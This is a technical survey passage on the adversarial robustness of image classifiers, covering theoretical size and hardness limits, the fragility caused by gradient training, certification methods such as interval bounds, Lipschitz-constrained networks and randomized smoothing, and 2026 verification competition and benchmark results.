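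Without robustness, about √n parameters are enough, apart from those that read the input. This doesn't contradict the figure of n given earlier, because these networks are very deep, and their output can be far more sensitive to their weights than the law allows. If ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), robustness requires no extra parameters, up to logarithms. For the digits, that threshold is one part in 8.4 million. Larger ratios require more parameters, but the known lower and upper limits are far apart. For ρ = 0.4, they are about 99,000 and 940 million parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only non-zero weights, and by that count about nd are enough for any fixed ratio below one half.

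The lower limit comes mainly from the first layer, which must have at least about ρ²d neurons when n exceeds d. Suppose one example lies at the origin and d others, with the opposite label, lie one unit from it, one on each axis. A first layer with m neurons responds to changes in at most m independent directions, so for at least one of the axis points, the part of its offset from the origin that affects the layer has length √(m/d) or less. An attacker can remove that part by moving this point and the example at the origin by half that length each. The network then gives both the same label, which is wrong for one of them. The attacker may move each point by ρ/2, which is enough whenever m is below ρ²d.

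### From training examples to new inputs

The law of robustness gives a necessary condition for fitting noise smoothly. It doesn't imply that a network with nd parameters is smooth, or that a smooth network is robust on new inputs. Peter cites a result by Bombari and colleagues that, in their setting, networks with a random first layer and a trained last layer are not robust at any size. The law also doesn't apply to models that don't fit the noise. If labels follow a simple smooth rule apart from occasional flips, a small model can learn the rule and get the flipped examples wrong.

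A network can fit its training data perfectly and smoothly without learning anything it can apply to new inputs. Shmalo's network of bumps does this with 2n neurons and a Lipschitz constant below 5. A new random input in high dimensions is nearly at right angles to every training example, so all the bumps are zero there and the network outputs no label. This would happen even if the labels followed a simple rule.

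Robustness on new inputs can require far larger networks than robustness on the training set. Li and colleagues proved that for some tasks the required size grows exponentially with the input dimension d, even if a flat boundary separates the two classes and the attacker's changes are arbitrarily small. For example, exponentially many well-spaced points could lie near a hyperplane, each shifted slightly to one side or the other according to its label. The hyperplane labels all of them correctly, but an attacker can easily push them across it. A robust classifier must label a whole neighbourhood of each point correctly. Doing this for every possible pattern of labels requires a class of classifiers with exponentially large VC dimension, which networks of moderate size don't have. If the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size grows exponentially with k instead of d.

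These are worst-case tasks, in which a point's label can't be predicted from its neighbours' labels. A learner would need exponentially many examples as well as an exponentially large network. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size also explains the poor robust accuracy of trained networks on new images, but their theorem doesn't show that the labels of photographs are this irregular.

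Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust test error a "fantastic" open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) began to address it using squared error. Suppose the label noise has variance σ² = 0.25 and a model with a Lipschitz constant of 5 fits its training labels exactly. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.05 can change the model's output by at most 0.25, so the robust training error is at most 0.25² = 0.0625. On new inputs, the robust error is at least 0.25, because no model can predict the noise. The robust test error therefore exceeds the robust training error by at least 0.1875.

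A smoother model has a larger guaranteed robust generalization gap. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap is at least 0.2475, because the robust training error is almost zero while the lower bound on the test error stays the same. The result therefore shows that fitting noise creates this gap, but not that smoothness closes it.

More and colleagues then used the gap to bound the Lipschitz constant. A class of functions can have a large gap only if it is rich enough to match random signs, which smooth functions are less able to do. For all bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant, this gives a lower limit on the constant of order n^(1/d), the same as the result of Wu and colleagues. For functions with low robust error on new inputs, the limit also depends on how far the attacker can move an input. But this second limit applies only if a fixed multiple of n^(−1/d) is smaller than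 γ, which is at most 1. For the digits, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10^784 images. Neither limit involves the number of parameters, which More and colleagues say would enter only under a further assumption about the inputs, such as isoperimetry.

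## Can robust classifiers be learned in reasonable time?

A learner with enough data and a large enough network may still be unable to find a robust classifier in a practical amount of time. Suppose it must choose among 2^1000 candidates, at least one of which makes no robust errors. About 14,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that every candidate that makes no robust errors on them has a robust error rate of at most 5% on new inputs. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but checking the candidates one by one could take 2^1000 steps. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For some tasks, under various assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn robustly even though ordinary learning is easy.

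### Hiding a hard problem behind an easy clue

Gourdeau and colleagues give the simplest proof. They start with any ordinary learning problem that has n-bit inputs and is too hard for efficient algorithms. They then repeat each bit of the input 2k + 1 times and add the correct label at the end. With n = 100 and k = 5, the new inputs have 1,101 bits.

Ordinary learning is now trivial, because a classifier can read the label from the last bit. An attacker who can flip five bits can flip that one, but can't change the majority in any block of 11 copies. So there is a robust classifier, which takes the majority in each block and applies the original rule to the result.

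An efficient algorithm for learning such a classifier would also solve the original problem. One could expand the original examples in the same way and train on them. To label a new string, one would expand it, append an arbitrary bit and run the robust classifier. At most that one bit would be wrong, so the robust classifier would still give the right answer.

This proof assumes only that some ordinary learning problem is hard. Such a problem exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and which cryptography depends on. The proof works under both the corrupted-instance and the error-region definitions. However, the task is highly artificial, because it is a hard problem with the answer attached.

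### Learning from averages

Bubeck and colleagues had earlier used the same trick in a geometric task. Their proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only algorithms in the statistical query model. In this model, the learner chooses a function of the input and label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution to within some error τ. It never sees individual examples. Most standard methods, including gradient descent, fit this model because they use the data only through averages.

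In the task, both classes look like standard Gaussians in most directions. In a few hidden directions, each class clusters around its own set of values. In a simple case, one class takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, while the other is 0 two thirds of the time, √3 one sixth of the time and −√3 one sixth of the time. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 1 for one class and 3 for the other. With more values per class, both can match the Gaussian's averages for as many powers as desired.

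A learner that knows the hidden directions can easily tell the classes apart, and the gaps between the classes' values along those directions make the classifier robust. If the learner doesn't know the directions, almost every query returns the same average as it would for a pure Gaussian. Bubeck and colleagues proved that finding a robust classifier takes a number of queries exponential in a power of the dimension d, even if the answers are extremely precise. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d would be enough.

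They then added one coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can determine the label from this coordinate, but an attacker who can move inputs by slightly more than ρ can hide the label by changing it.

The statistical query model leaves out a few methods, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly. Bubeck and colleagues believe that their task is hard for these methods too, but could not prove it. They said the most important question for their thesis is whether natural data can be hard in this way.

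### Cryptographic tasks

In a follow-up with Lee, the same researchers extended the result to all efficient algorithms by assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. One class contains outputs of a pseudorandom generator, which no efficient algorithm can tell from random strings without a secret key. The other contains truly random strings, and an extra bit again reveals the class. A classifier with the key built in can be robust, but the known method has to try undoing every possible set of flips. A 2,000-bit string has about 1.3 billion possible sets of three flips and more than 10^47 sets of 20.

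Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan removed this limit in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. Each input encodes a random string x and one more bit in an error-correcting code, so both can be recovered after many flips. The encoded bit is F(x) in one class and its opposite in the other, where F is a function that looks random to anyone without its key. Another bit, separate from the code and unprotected, reveals the class. A classifier that contains the key can decode the input and compare the encoded bit with F(x), even after an attacker has flipped an eighth of the bits. Learning to do this without the key would require predicting F, which no efficient algorithm can do if one-way functions exist. If F is instead a function that no efficient algorithm can compute on typical inputs, no efficient robust classifier exists at all, although a slow one does.

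In another of their tasks, one class consists of strings that satisfy a fixed set of parity rules, and the other consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. No extra bit reveals the label, but a learner can work out the rules from clean examples by solving linear equations. An attacker who flips a few random bits turns this into the learning parity with noise problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. If it is, no efficient algorithm can learn to do better than chance on the attacked inputs. The rules can be chosen together with a secret key that makes efficient robust classification possible. Degwekar and colleagues consider this their more natural example because researchers had already studied the problem for other reasons.

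Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that a task has a robust classifier, but some efficient attacker defeats every classifier that efficient algorithms can learn. The attacked inputs from the two classes must then have very different distributions, since the robust classifier tells them apart, yet no efficient algorithm can learn to distinguish them. Any such pair of distributions can be used to build a one-way function. The result is therefore a "win-win": either efficient robust learning is possible or the task provides new cryptography. They would find it very surprising if classifying images yielded cryptography. They tentatively suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm for finding it exists but hasn't been discovered yet.

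The converse requires a single efficient attacker who succeeds against every learned classifier, which the paper acknowledges is a strong condition. Robust image classification could be hard in milder ways that the converse would not cover. Each classifier might require a different attack, or robust accuracy might be stuck above chance but too low to be useful.

### Robust linear classifiers

Some families of classifiers can be learned robustly and efficiently when the data distribution is well behaved. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, the fraction within a distance r of a flat boundary is at most about 0.8r, or 4% when r = 0.05. Any linear classifier therefore has a small boundary volume, however it was learned.

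Finding a good linear classifier is difficult when none fits the labels perfectly, a setting called agnostic learning. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. If that factor were 10 and the best possible error were 5%, the algorithm would be guaranteed only an error of at most 50%, which random guessing also achieves.

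The standard way to come within ε of the best error is polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² to the labels and classifies an input as positive when the polynomial exceeds a threshold. This classifier can be very fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates changes whenever one of them changes sign, and 55% of Gaussian inputs have at least one of those coordinates within 0.01 of zero. Only 0.8% of inputs are within that distance of a linear classifier's boundary.

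*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) fixed this problem. Its algorithm considers only polynomials whose answers rarely change under random noise. It then corrects the resulting classifier by sampling random points around an input and reversing the answer there if it differs from the answers at too many of those points. The final classifier's error is within a constant times ε of the best linear classifier's, and its boundary volume is at most a constant times r + ε. The running time is about d^(1/ε²), with logarithmic factors in the exponent, which matches the running time of non-robust polynomial regression.

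The correction step fails for more complicated shapes. If the "yes" region includes a band much thinner than r, most random points around an input in the band fall outside the band, so the correction erases it.

### An extra coordinate for distance to the boundary

In November 2026, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan's *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* extended efficient robust learning to classifiers of any shape whose boundary volume is at most K × r for every distance r. Linear classifiers and balls satisfy this with a constant K. For an intersection of m half-spaces, K grows like √(log m). For standard Gaussian inputs, their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is at most ε above that of the best classifier with this property. The classifier it finds has a boundary volume of at most a constant times Kr at the chosen r.

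A natural approach is to fit a polynomial p that rarely varies much within distance r of an input, and then pick a random threshold between 0 and 1. If p ranges from 0.62 to 0.70 around an input, only 8% of thresholds put a decision boundary there. TRADES does something similar for neural networks, using attacks to estimate the variation. But computing the exact range of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

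The algorithm avoids this computation by adding a coordinate a to the input, giving a polynomial Q(x, a). For an ideal classifier, setting a = r expands the "yes" region by a distance r in every direction, and setting a = −r shrinks it by the same distance. An input lies near the boundary exactly when it is inside the expanded region but outside the shrunken one. The training examples are labeled only at a = 0, so they do not directly show how far any input is from the boundary.

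A consistency condition supplies the missing information:

length of the gradient of Q in x ≤ rate of change of Q in a.

This works because Q(y, 0) lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) for every y within r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), a falls by r while the input moves by at most r. By the condition, the fall in a lowers Q at least as fast as the input's movement can raise it, so Q(y, 0) is at most Q(x, r). The same argument starting from (x, −r) shows that Q(y, 0) is at least Q(x, −r).

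Two evaluations of Q therefore bound its values over the whole ball. If Q(x, −r) = 0.55 and Q(x, r) = 0.75, a random threshold has at most a 20% chance of putting a boundary near x. The algorithm minimises the average difference between Q(x, 0) and the label, while limiting the average gap between Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r). This problem is convex, so every local minimum is global.

The proof that a good polynomial exists requires relaxing the condition slightly, so the algorithm allows an extremely small average violation. It then smooths Q with Gaussian noise, which makes the bounds hold, with a small margin, around all but a few inputs. A single threshold may not give both low error and a small boundary volume, so the algorithm finds three thresholds that work well together and uses each in different parallel strips of the input space. The idea of the extra coordinate came from GPT-5.6 Sol,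 an OpenAI model.

### Why the algorithm is not yet practical

The running time is

d^(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴),

with logarithmic factors in the exponent. For fixed K and ε this is polynomial in d, but the power can be enormous. Suppose K = 1 and both ε and r are 0.1. Without constants or logarithms, K²/ε² gives a polynomial of degree 100. The paper's formula for the degree gives about 3,800, even with the most favourable constants it permits. The polynomial then has this many coefficients:

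| Input coordinates | Degree 100 | Degree 3,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 177,000 | 9 billion |
| 10 | 5 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^31 |
| 784 (handwritten digits) | 10^134 | more than 10^900 |

When Kr is no larger than about ε, the exponent in the running time matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound for statistical query algorithms that learn the same family without any robustness requirement. Robustness is therefore not the main reason learning takes this long. A practical method would have to use more structure than a small boundary volume, accept a weaker accuracy guarantee, or work outside the statistical query model.

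### What the Gaussian assumption provides

The proof relies on Gaussian inputs in two main ways. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the input rarely changes the answer of a classifier with a small boundary volume, so smoothing the classifier reduces its accuracy only slightly. Smoothed functions are also close to polynomials of limited degree, which the algorithm can search.

Without assumptions about the data, learning this family can require exponentially many examples, because the inputs could be exponentially many well-spaced points with unrelated labels, as in the worst-case tasks of the previous section.

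Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan extend their result to strongly log-concave distributions, whose density falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian's in every direction. The extension depends on a polynomial approximation theorem that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026. Photographs are not known to follow such a distribution, and the evidence that each class occupies a small, separate region suggests they don't.

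Even for Gaussian inputs, the algorithm can't remove the vulnerability that concentration of measure causes. In 784 dimensions, r = 0.1 is less than half a percent of a typical input's length, but any classifier that gives each label to half of the inputs has a boundary volume of at least 8% at that distance.

### Why gradient training can choose fragile networks

Training a neural network by gradient descent may produce a fragile network even when a robust one of the same size fits the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks whose training examples are nearly at right angles to one another.

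Suppose 2,500 training examples in 10,000 dimensions each have length 100 and are all at right angles to each other, with half in each class. A robust network can use one neuron per example, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off unless the input is close to its example. No change shorter than about 25 can then reverse the label of any training example.

A linear function also fits these examples. Its weights are the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label and divided by 10,000. It gives every example a score of exactly 1 or −1, but moving any example by just over 2 can reverse the sign of its score. Two neurons can compute this function with weights and biases whose squares add up to 2. In the robust network, the squares add up to about 5,000, mostly because of the biases and output weights.

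Gradient training favours small weights. Vardi and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using standard losses. Once gradient flow fits all the examples, it approaches networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for having the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. (The overall scale of the weights is ignored because it doesn't affect the labels.) They proved that all such networks are fragile, however wide. With m examples divided fairly evenly between the classes, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m) can reverse the answer on every training example. In the example above, √(d/m) is 2.

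The harmful change is a multiple of the same sum that defines the linear function. The attacker subtracts this change from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Because the change's direction depends only on the training data, it works against every network this training could produce. This may partly explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The theorem covers only small data sets. It allows at most about d/3 examples when they are exactly at right angles to each other, and roughly √d when they are random inputs on a sphere. Vardi and colleagues proved a version for larger data sets in which only a limited number of examples have the minimum score. In their experiments, the same kind of change reversed the labels of almost all examples even when there were many more examples than dimensions, and making the network wider didn't help.

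*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends this work to data that form well-separated clusters. Gradient flow on such data leads to networks that classify new inputs accurately but remain vulnerable to small changes, even though robust networks that fit the data exist. High accuracy on new inputs therefore doesn't show that training has found a robust solution. These theorems concern ordinary training on unaltered examples, and don't show that adversarial training, which minimises a different loss, has the same bias.

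## What can be proved about a trained model?

A network that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one, as most published defences did. A certificate rules this out for a given input by proving that no allowed change to it alters the model's answer. Researchers summarise certificates by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Certified accuracy can't exceed the model's true robust accuracy, which in turn can't exceed its accuracy against any particular attack.

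A network with two neurons shows how the main methods of proof differ. It takes a single number x, computes the score

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The score equals 1 − |x|, so at x = 0 no change smaller than 1 can alter the answer.

### Checking every case

A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. If every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, can then quickly find the lowest score. In the example, the score is 1 − x when only the first neuron is on and 1 + x when only the second is. If x can move by up to 0.9 from zero, the lowest score is 0.1 in both cases, which proves that the answer stays "yes".

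*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU neurons. A network with 300 of them can have up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues reduced the work in *Reluplex* (2017) by splitting into cases only when simpler steps stopped making progress. On networks of this size from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

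No exact method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues proved this by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the 3-SAT problem, one must choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "a or b or not c" holds if at least one of its three parts is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron per clause is enough to compute

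1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three parts),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. With 50 clauses, the total reaches 50 only if some choice satisfies them all. Extra neurons exclude in-between inputs, such as three parts of one third each, which would also give 1. Deciding whether the network's output can reach 50 therefore solves the puzzle.

This result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the competing programs solved the whole set.

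### Faster bounds that lose precision

Interval bound propagation computes only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's output, layer by layer, so it doesn't need to split into cases. If x lies between −0.6 and 0.6, each neuron in the example outputs between 0 and 0.6, so the calculation puts the score between −0.2 and 1. The true minimum is 0.4. The calculated minimum is lower because the calculation includes the case where both neurons output 0.6 at once, which no value of x can produce. The method can therefore certify only changes smaller than 0.5, half the true distance.

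Linear bounds record how neurons depend on the input. For x between −t and t, ReLU(x) is at most (x + t)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + t)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels, so the score is at least 1 − t, which is its exact minimum. For larger networks, there is usually a gap between the bound and the true minimum. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 competition, adjusts the slopes of such lines to tighten the bounds and splits on individual neurons if the bounds are still inconclusive.

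Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that better training can't remove all of the imprecision of interval bounds. They considered three points, at −2, 0 and 2, with only the middle one labelled "yes". A two-neuron network can classify all three correctly, and still does so when they are moved by any distance less than 1, the largest limit possible. But no ReLU network allows interval bounds to prove this for every distance below 1.

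Any network that is robust at all those distances must score exactly zero at −1 and 1, where the answer switches. Mirman and colleagues showed that when two inputs have the same score, the interval calculation for some strictly shorter range between them includes that score. The calculation therefore can't exclude zero on some range between −1 and 1, even though the true score there is always positive.

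In the two-neuron network, one neuron outputs 1 and the other outputs 0 at x = 1, and these outputs swap at x = −1. The midpoint of the two output pairs has both neurons at one half, so the sum is still 1. Once x can range from −0.5 to 0.5, the interval calculation treats this midpoint as possible, though no single x produces it.

This theorem rules out only a perfect result, and doesn't establish how much of the distance must be lost. A stronger limit applies to networks with a single hidden layer. If labels alternate along a line of points spaced 2 apart, interval bounds can't certify a distance of 0.5 around every point when there are nine or more points, or a distance of 0.1 when there are 25 or more. Yet for any number of points, such a network exists that is robust at every distance below 1. Mirman and colleagues also cite results that two hidden layers are enough to approximate functions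 in a form that intervals can analyse well.

In practice, developers train networks so that the bounds are tight. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds that has 35.4% accuracy under attacks that change each input value by up to 8/255, and 35.3% certified accuracy. Nearly all the images that withstood the attacks are therefore certified, but the network's ordinary accuracy is only 48.9%.

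### Networks that cannot amplify a change

Dividing a score by a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant gives a certified distance without analyzing individual neurons, but a good bound is hard to find. In the two-neuron example, the true constant is 1, but each of the two linear layers can stretch a change by a factor of √2. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives a bound of 2, which again certifies only half the true distance. For AlexNet, the product was about 790,000.

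In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this problem by building networks mainly from layers that preserve distances. These layers have orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their inputs. Multiplying the layers' constants gives 1, and the network's true constant is usually not far below that.

Standard image networks also use convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours using fixed weights. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly also reversing the sign of every pixel value. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts.

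If a network's list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 per unit of change in the input. If the top score leads every other score by at least 0.2, then no input change of length up to 0.14 can change the answer. Computing this guarantee takes one run of the network.

The restriction makes the data harder to fit, because scores can't change steeply between similar images of different classes. Larger networks partly compensate. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy for changes of length 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making a 32-layer network four times as wide.

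### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. It classifies many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and returns the most common prediction. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly how much robustness this guarantees.

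Suppose the original classifier, called the base classifier, labels a share p of the noisy copies of an image "cat", and an attacker then moves the image by a distance r. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, "cat" loses the most votes if all the points with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Then only the noise along the direction of the move matters, and that noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian.

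Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. For "cat" to have a share p of the votes, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The attacker's move brings the image closer to the boundary by r, and "cat" keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, this is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A 90% vote gives 0.64, and a 60% vote only 0.13. If the vote share is all that is known about the base classifier, no larger radius is possible, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the same vote share and fails just beyond R. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives a larger radius when the runner-up's share is also known:

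R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(share of the winner) − Φ⁻¹(share of the runner-up)).

If "cat" has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the radius rises from 0.13 to 0.38.

For a neural network, the true vote share can only be estimated from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the true share is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.91. Certifying a large radius therefore takes many runs of the network, and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong.

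### What the radius means for an image

An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.16, the certified radius, evenly over all of them, each value changes by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about three quarters of one of the 255 grey-level steps from black to white. The noise has a typical length of 194, which is 167 times the certified radius.

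The same certificate allows much larger changes to a few values. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change of length 1 could alter one value by 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8. They also note that larger images can tolerate more noise. If we double the width and height of an image, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so a classifier can withstand about twice the noise level. The certified radius doubles too, but so does the length of a change that alters every value by a fixed amount, so the guarantee per value stays about the same.

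In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) asked whether another kind of noise could do better when an attacker can change every value in an image by up to ε. They proved that, for a fixed lead in the vote, any noise that guarantees robustness to such changes for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least order ε√n in 99% of the image's n values.

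Changing every value by ε moves the image a distance of ε√n. Unless the noise spreads about as far in that direction, some base classifier can distinguish noisy copies of the original image from noisy copies of the shifted one and classify them differently. The attacker can choose the sign of each change separately, so the noise must spread this far in every direction the attacker can choose. The variance of the noise averaged over these directions equals its average variance per value, which must therefore be of order ε²n.

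If we ignore the constant, this standard deviation is about 12 times the full range from black to white for an image with 150,528 values and ε = 8/255, so the noise would hide any photograph. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and ε = 2/255, it is 0.43, which is within the range that smoothing methods use.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each value. At a fixed noise level, the certified change per value shrinks roughly as 1/√n for all such noise, so Gaussian noise is close to the best choice. These results limit what can be proved from vote shares. A particular smoothed network may still be robust to larger changes, and a proof that also used the network's weights might show this.

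### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives recent results for each approach. The first three rows come from Ladner and colleagues, and the next four from Hu and colleagues. The smoothing results come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). TinyImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Images | Allowed change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
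|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | Bounds with case splits | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Bounds with case splits | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 per value | Bounds with case splits | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.14 | Lipschitz limit | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.42 | Lipschitz limit | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Length 0.14 | Lipschitz limit | 57.0% | 41.2% |
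| ImageNet | Length 1 | Lipschitz limit | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.75 | Smoothing | up to 85.4% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | Length 1.5 | Smoothing | up to 72.3% | 32.7% |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more images at length 1.5 than the Lipschitz-limited network does at length 1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had used smoothing to certify 37% of images at length 1. Some of the strongest smoothing methods first clean the noisy image with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method runs 9 to 12 times faster than the best of these on ImageNet but certifies fewer images.

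The record for changes of 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 35.5% in the table. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders there. Still, 35.5% is only half of the 71% that one of the most robust adversarially trained networks achieves against attacks of this size. Part of that gap may be fragility that attacks haven't found yet, but much of it probably reflects what a network gives up to be provable. The networks are also small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses seven layers, as does other recent work on training for certificates.

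### How large a network can be verified

Thirteen programs took part in the July 2026 verification competition. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it, which covered changes ranging from one pixel to every pixel. But the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, the same program proved 123 of 200 properties when each input value could change by up to 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per property.

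A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200. However, the developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed this test set, had removed most images with adversarial examples, so the set would not reveal whether a program declares networks robust too readily. Across the main track, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and seven other programs, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one such answer. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that other software can check. Rounding is also a problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while real networks run with limited precision.

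Time limits can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report on two CIFAR-10 networks, one wider than the other, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and each input value changed by up to 2/255. The narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and 6.6% of its images timed out. The wider one had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and 14.3% timed out. The true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.6% for the narrower network and 74.6% for the wider one. Across six such networks, the images that timed out took almost 35 days of computing.

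### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the stated perturbation set. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lists a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy for changes of length 0.14. Its accuracy fell to 21.0% when attackers could change each value by 8/255. The certificates were still valid, because changes of that kind can have a length of 1.74, about 12 times what the certificates cover. The certificates also don't cover a rotated image or new lighting, unless the change is very small in every pixel. Tampering with the training data requires a different kind of certificate.

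A certificate also does not show that the original answer was right. A classifier that labels every image a cat has a valid certificate for every image at every distance. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only test images that the model labels correctly, but the correct labels are not available when the model is in use. The system then receives only an input that someone may already have changed. A certificate of radius R around that input proves that any original within R would have received the same answer, so if the model misclassifies the original, it makes the same mistake on the changed input.

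## Do systems become robust as they grow more capable?

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench lists for comparison labels 94.8% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Accuracy alone therefore gives no protection. Measurements on images, the board game Go and language models show how much growing capability improves worst-case performance. They also give some evidence about whether each system is limited by its data, network size, computation or training method.

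### The best scores on image benchmarks

*RobustBench*, a benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its site also collects results from adaptive attacks and reports the lowest accuracy found for each network. The benchmark generally accepts only defences that leave gradients usable, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while making predictions. These rules exclude defences like those Athalye and colleagues broke.

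The first row of the table shows the top network on the site's list as of April 2026. The other rows and the last column come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones.

| Images | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
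| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

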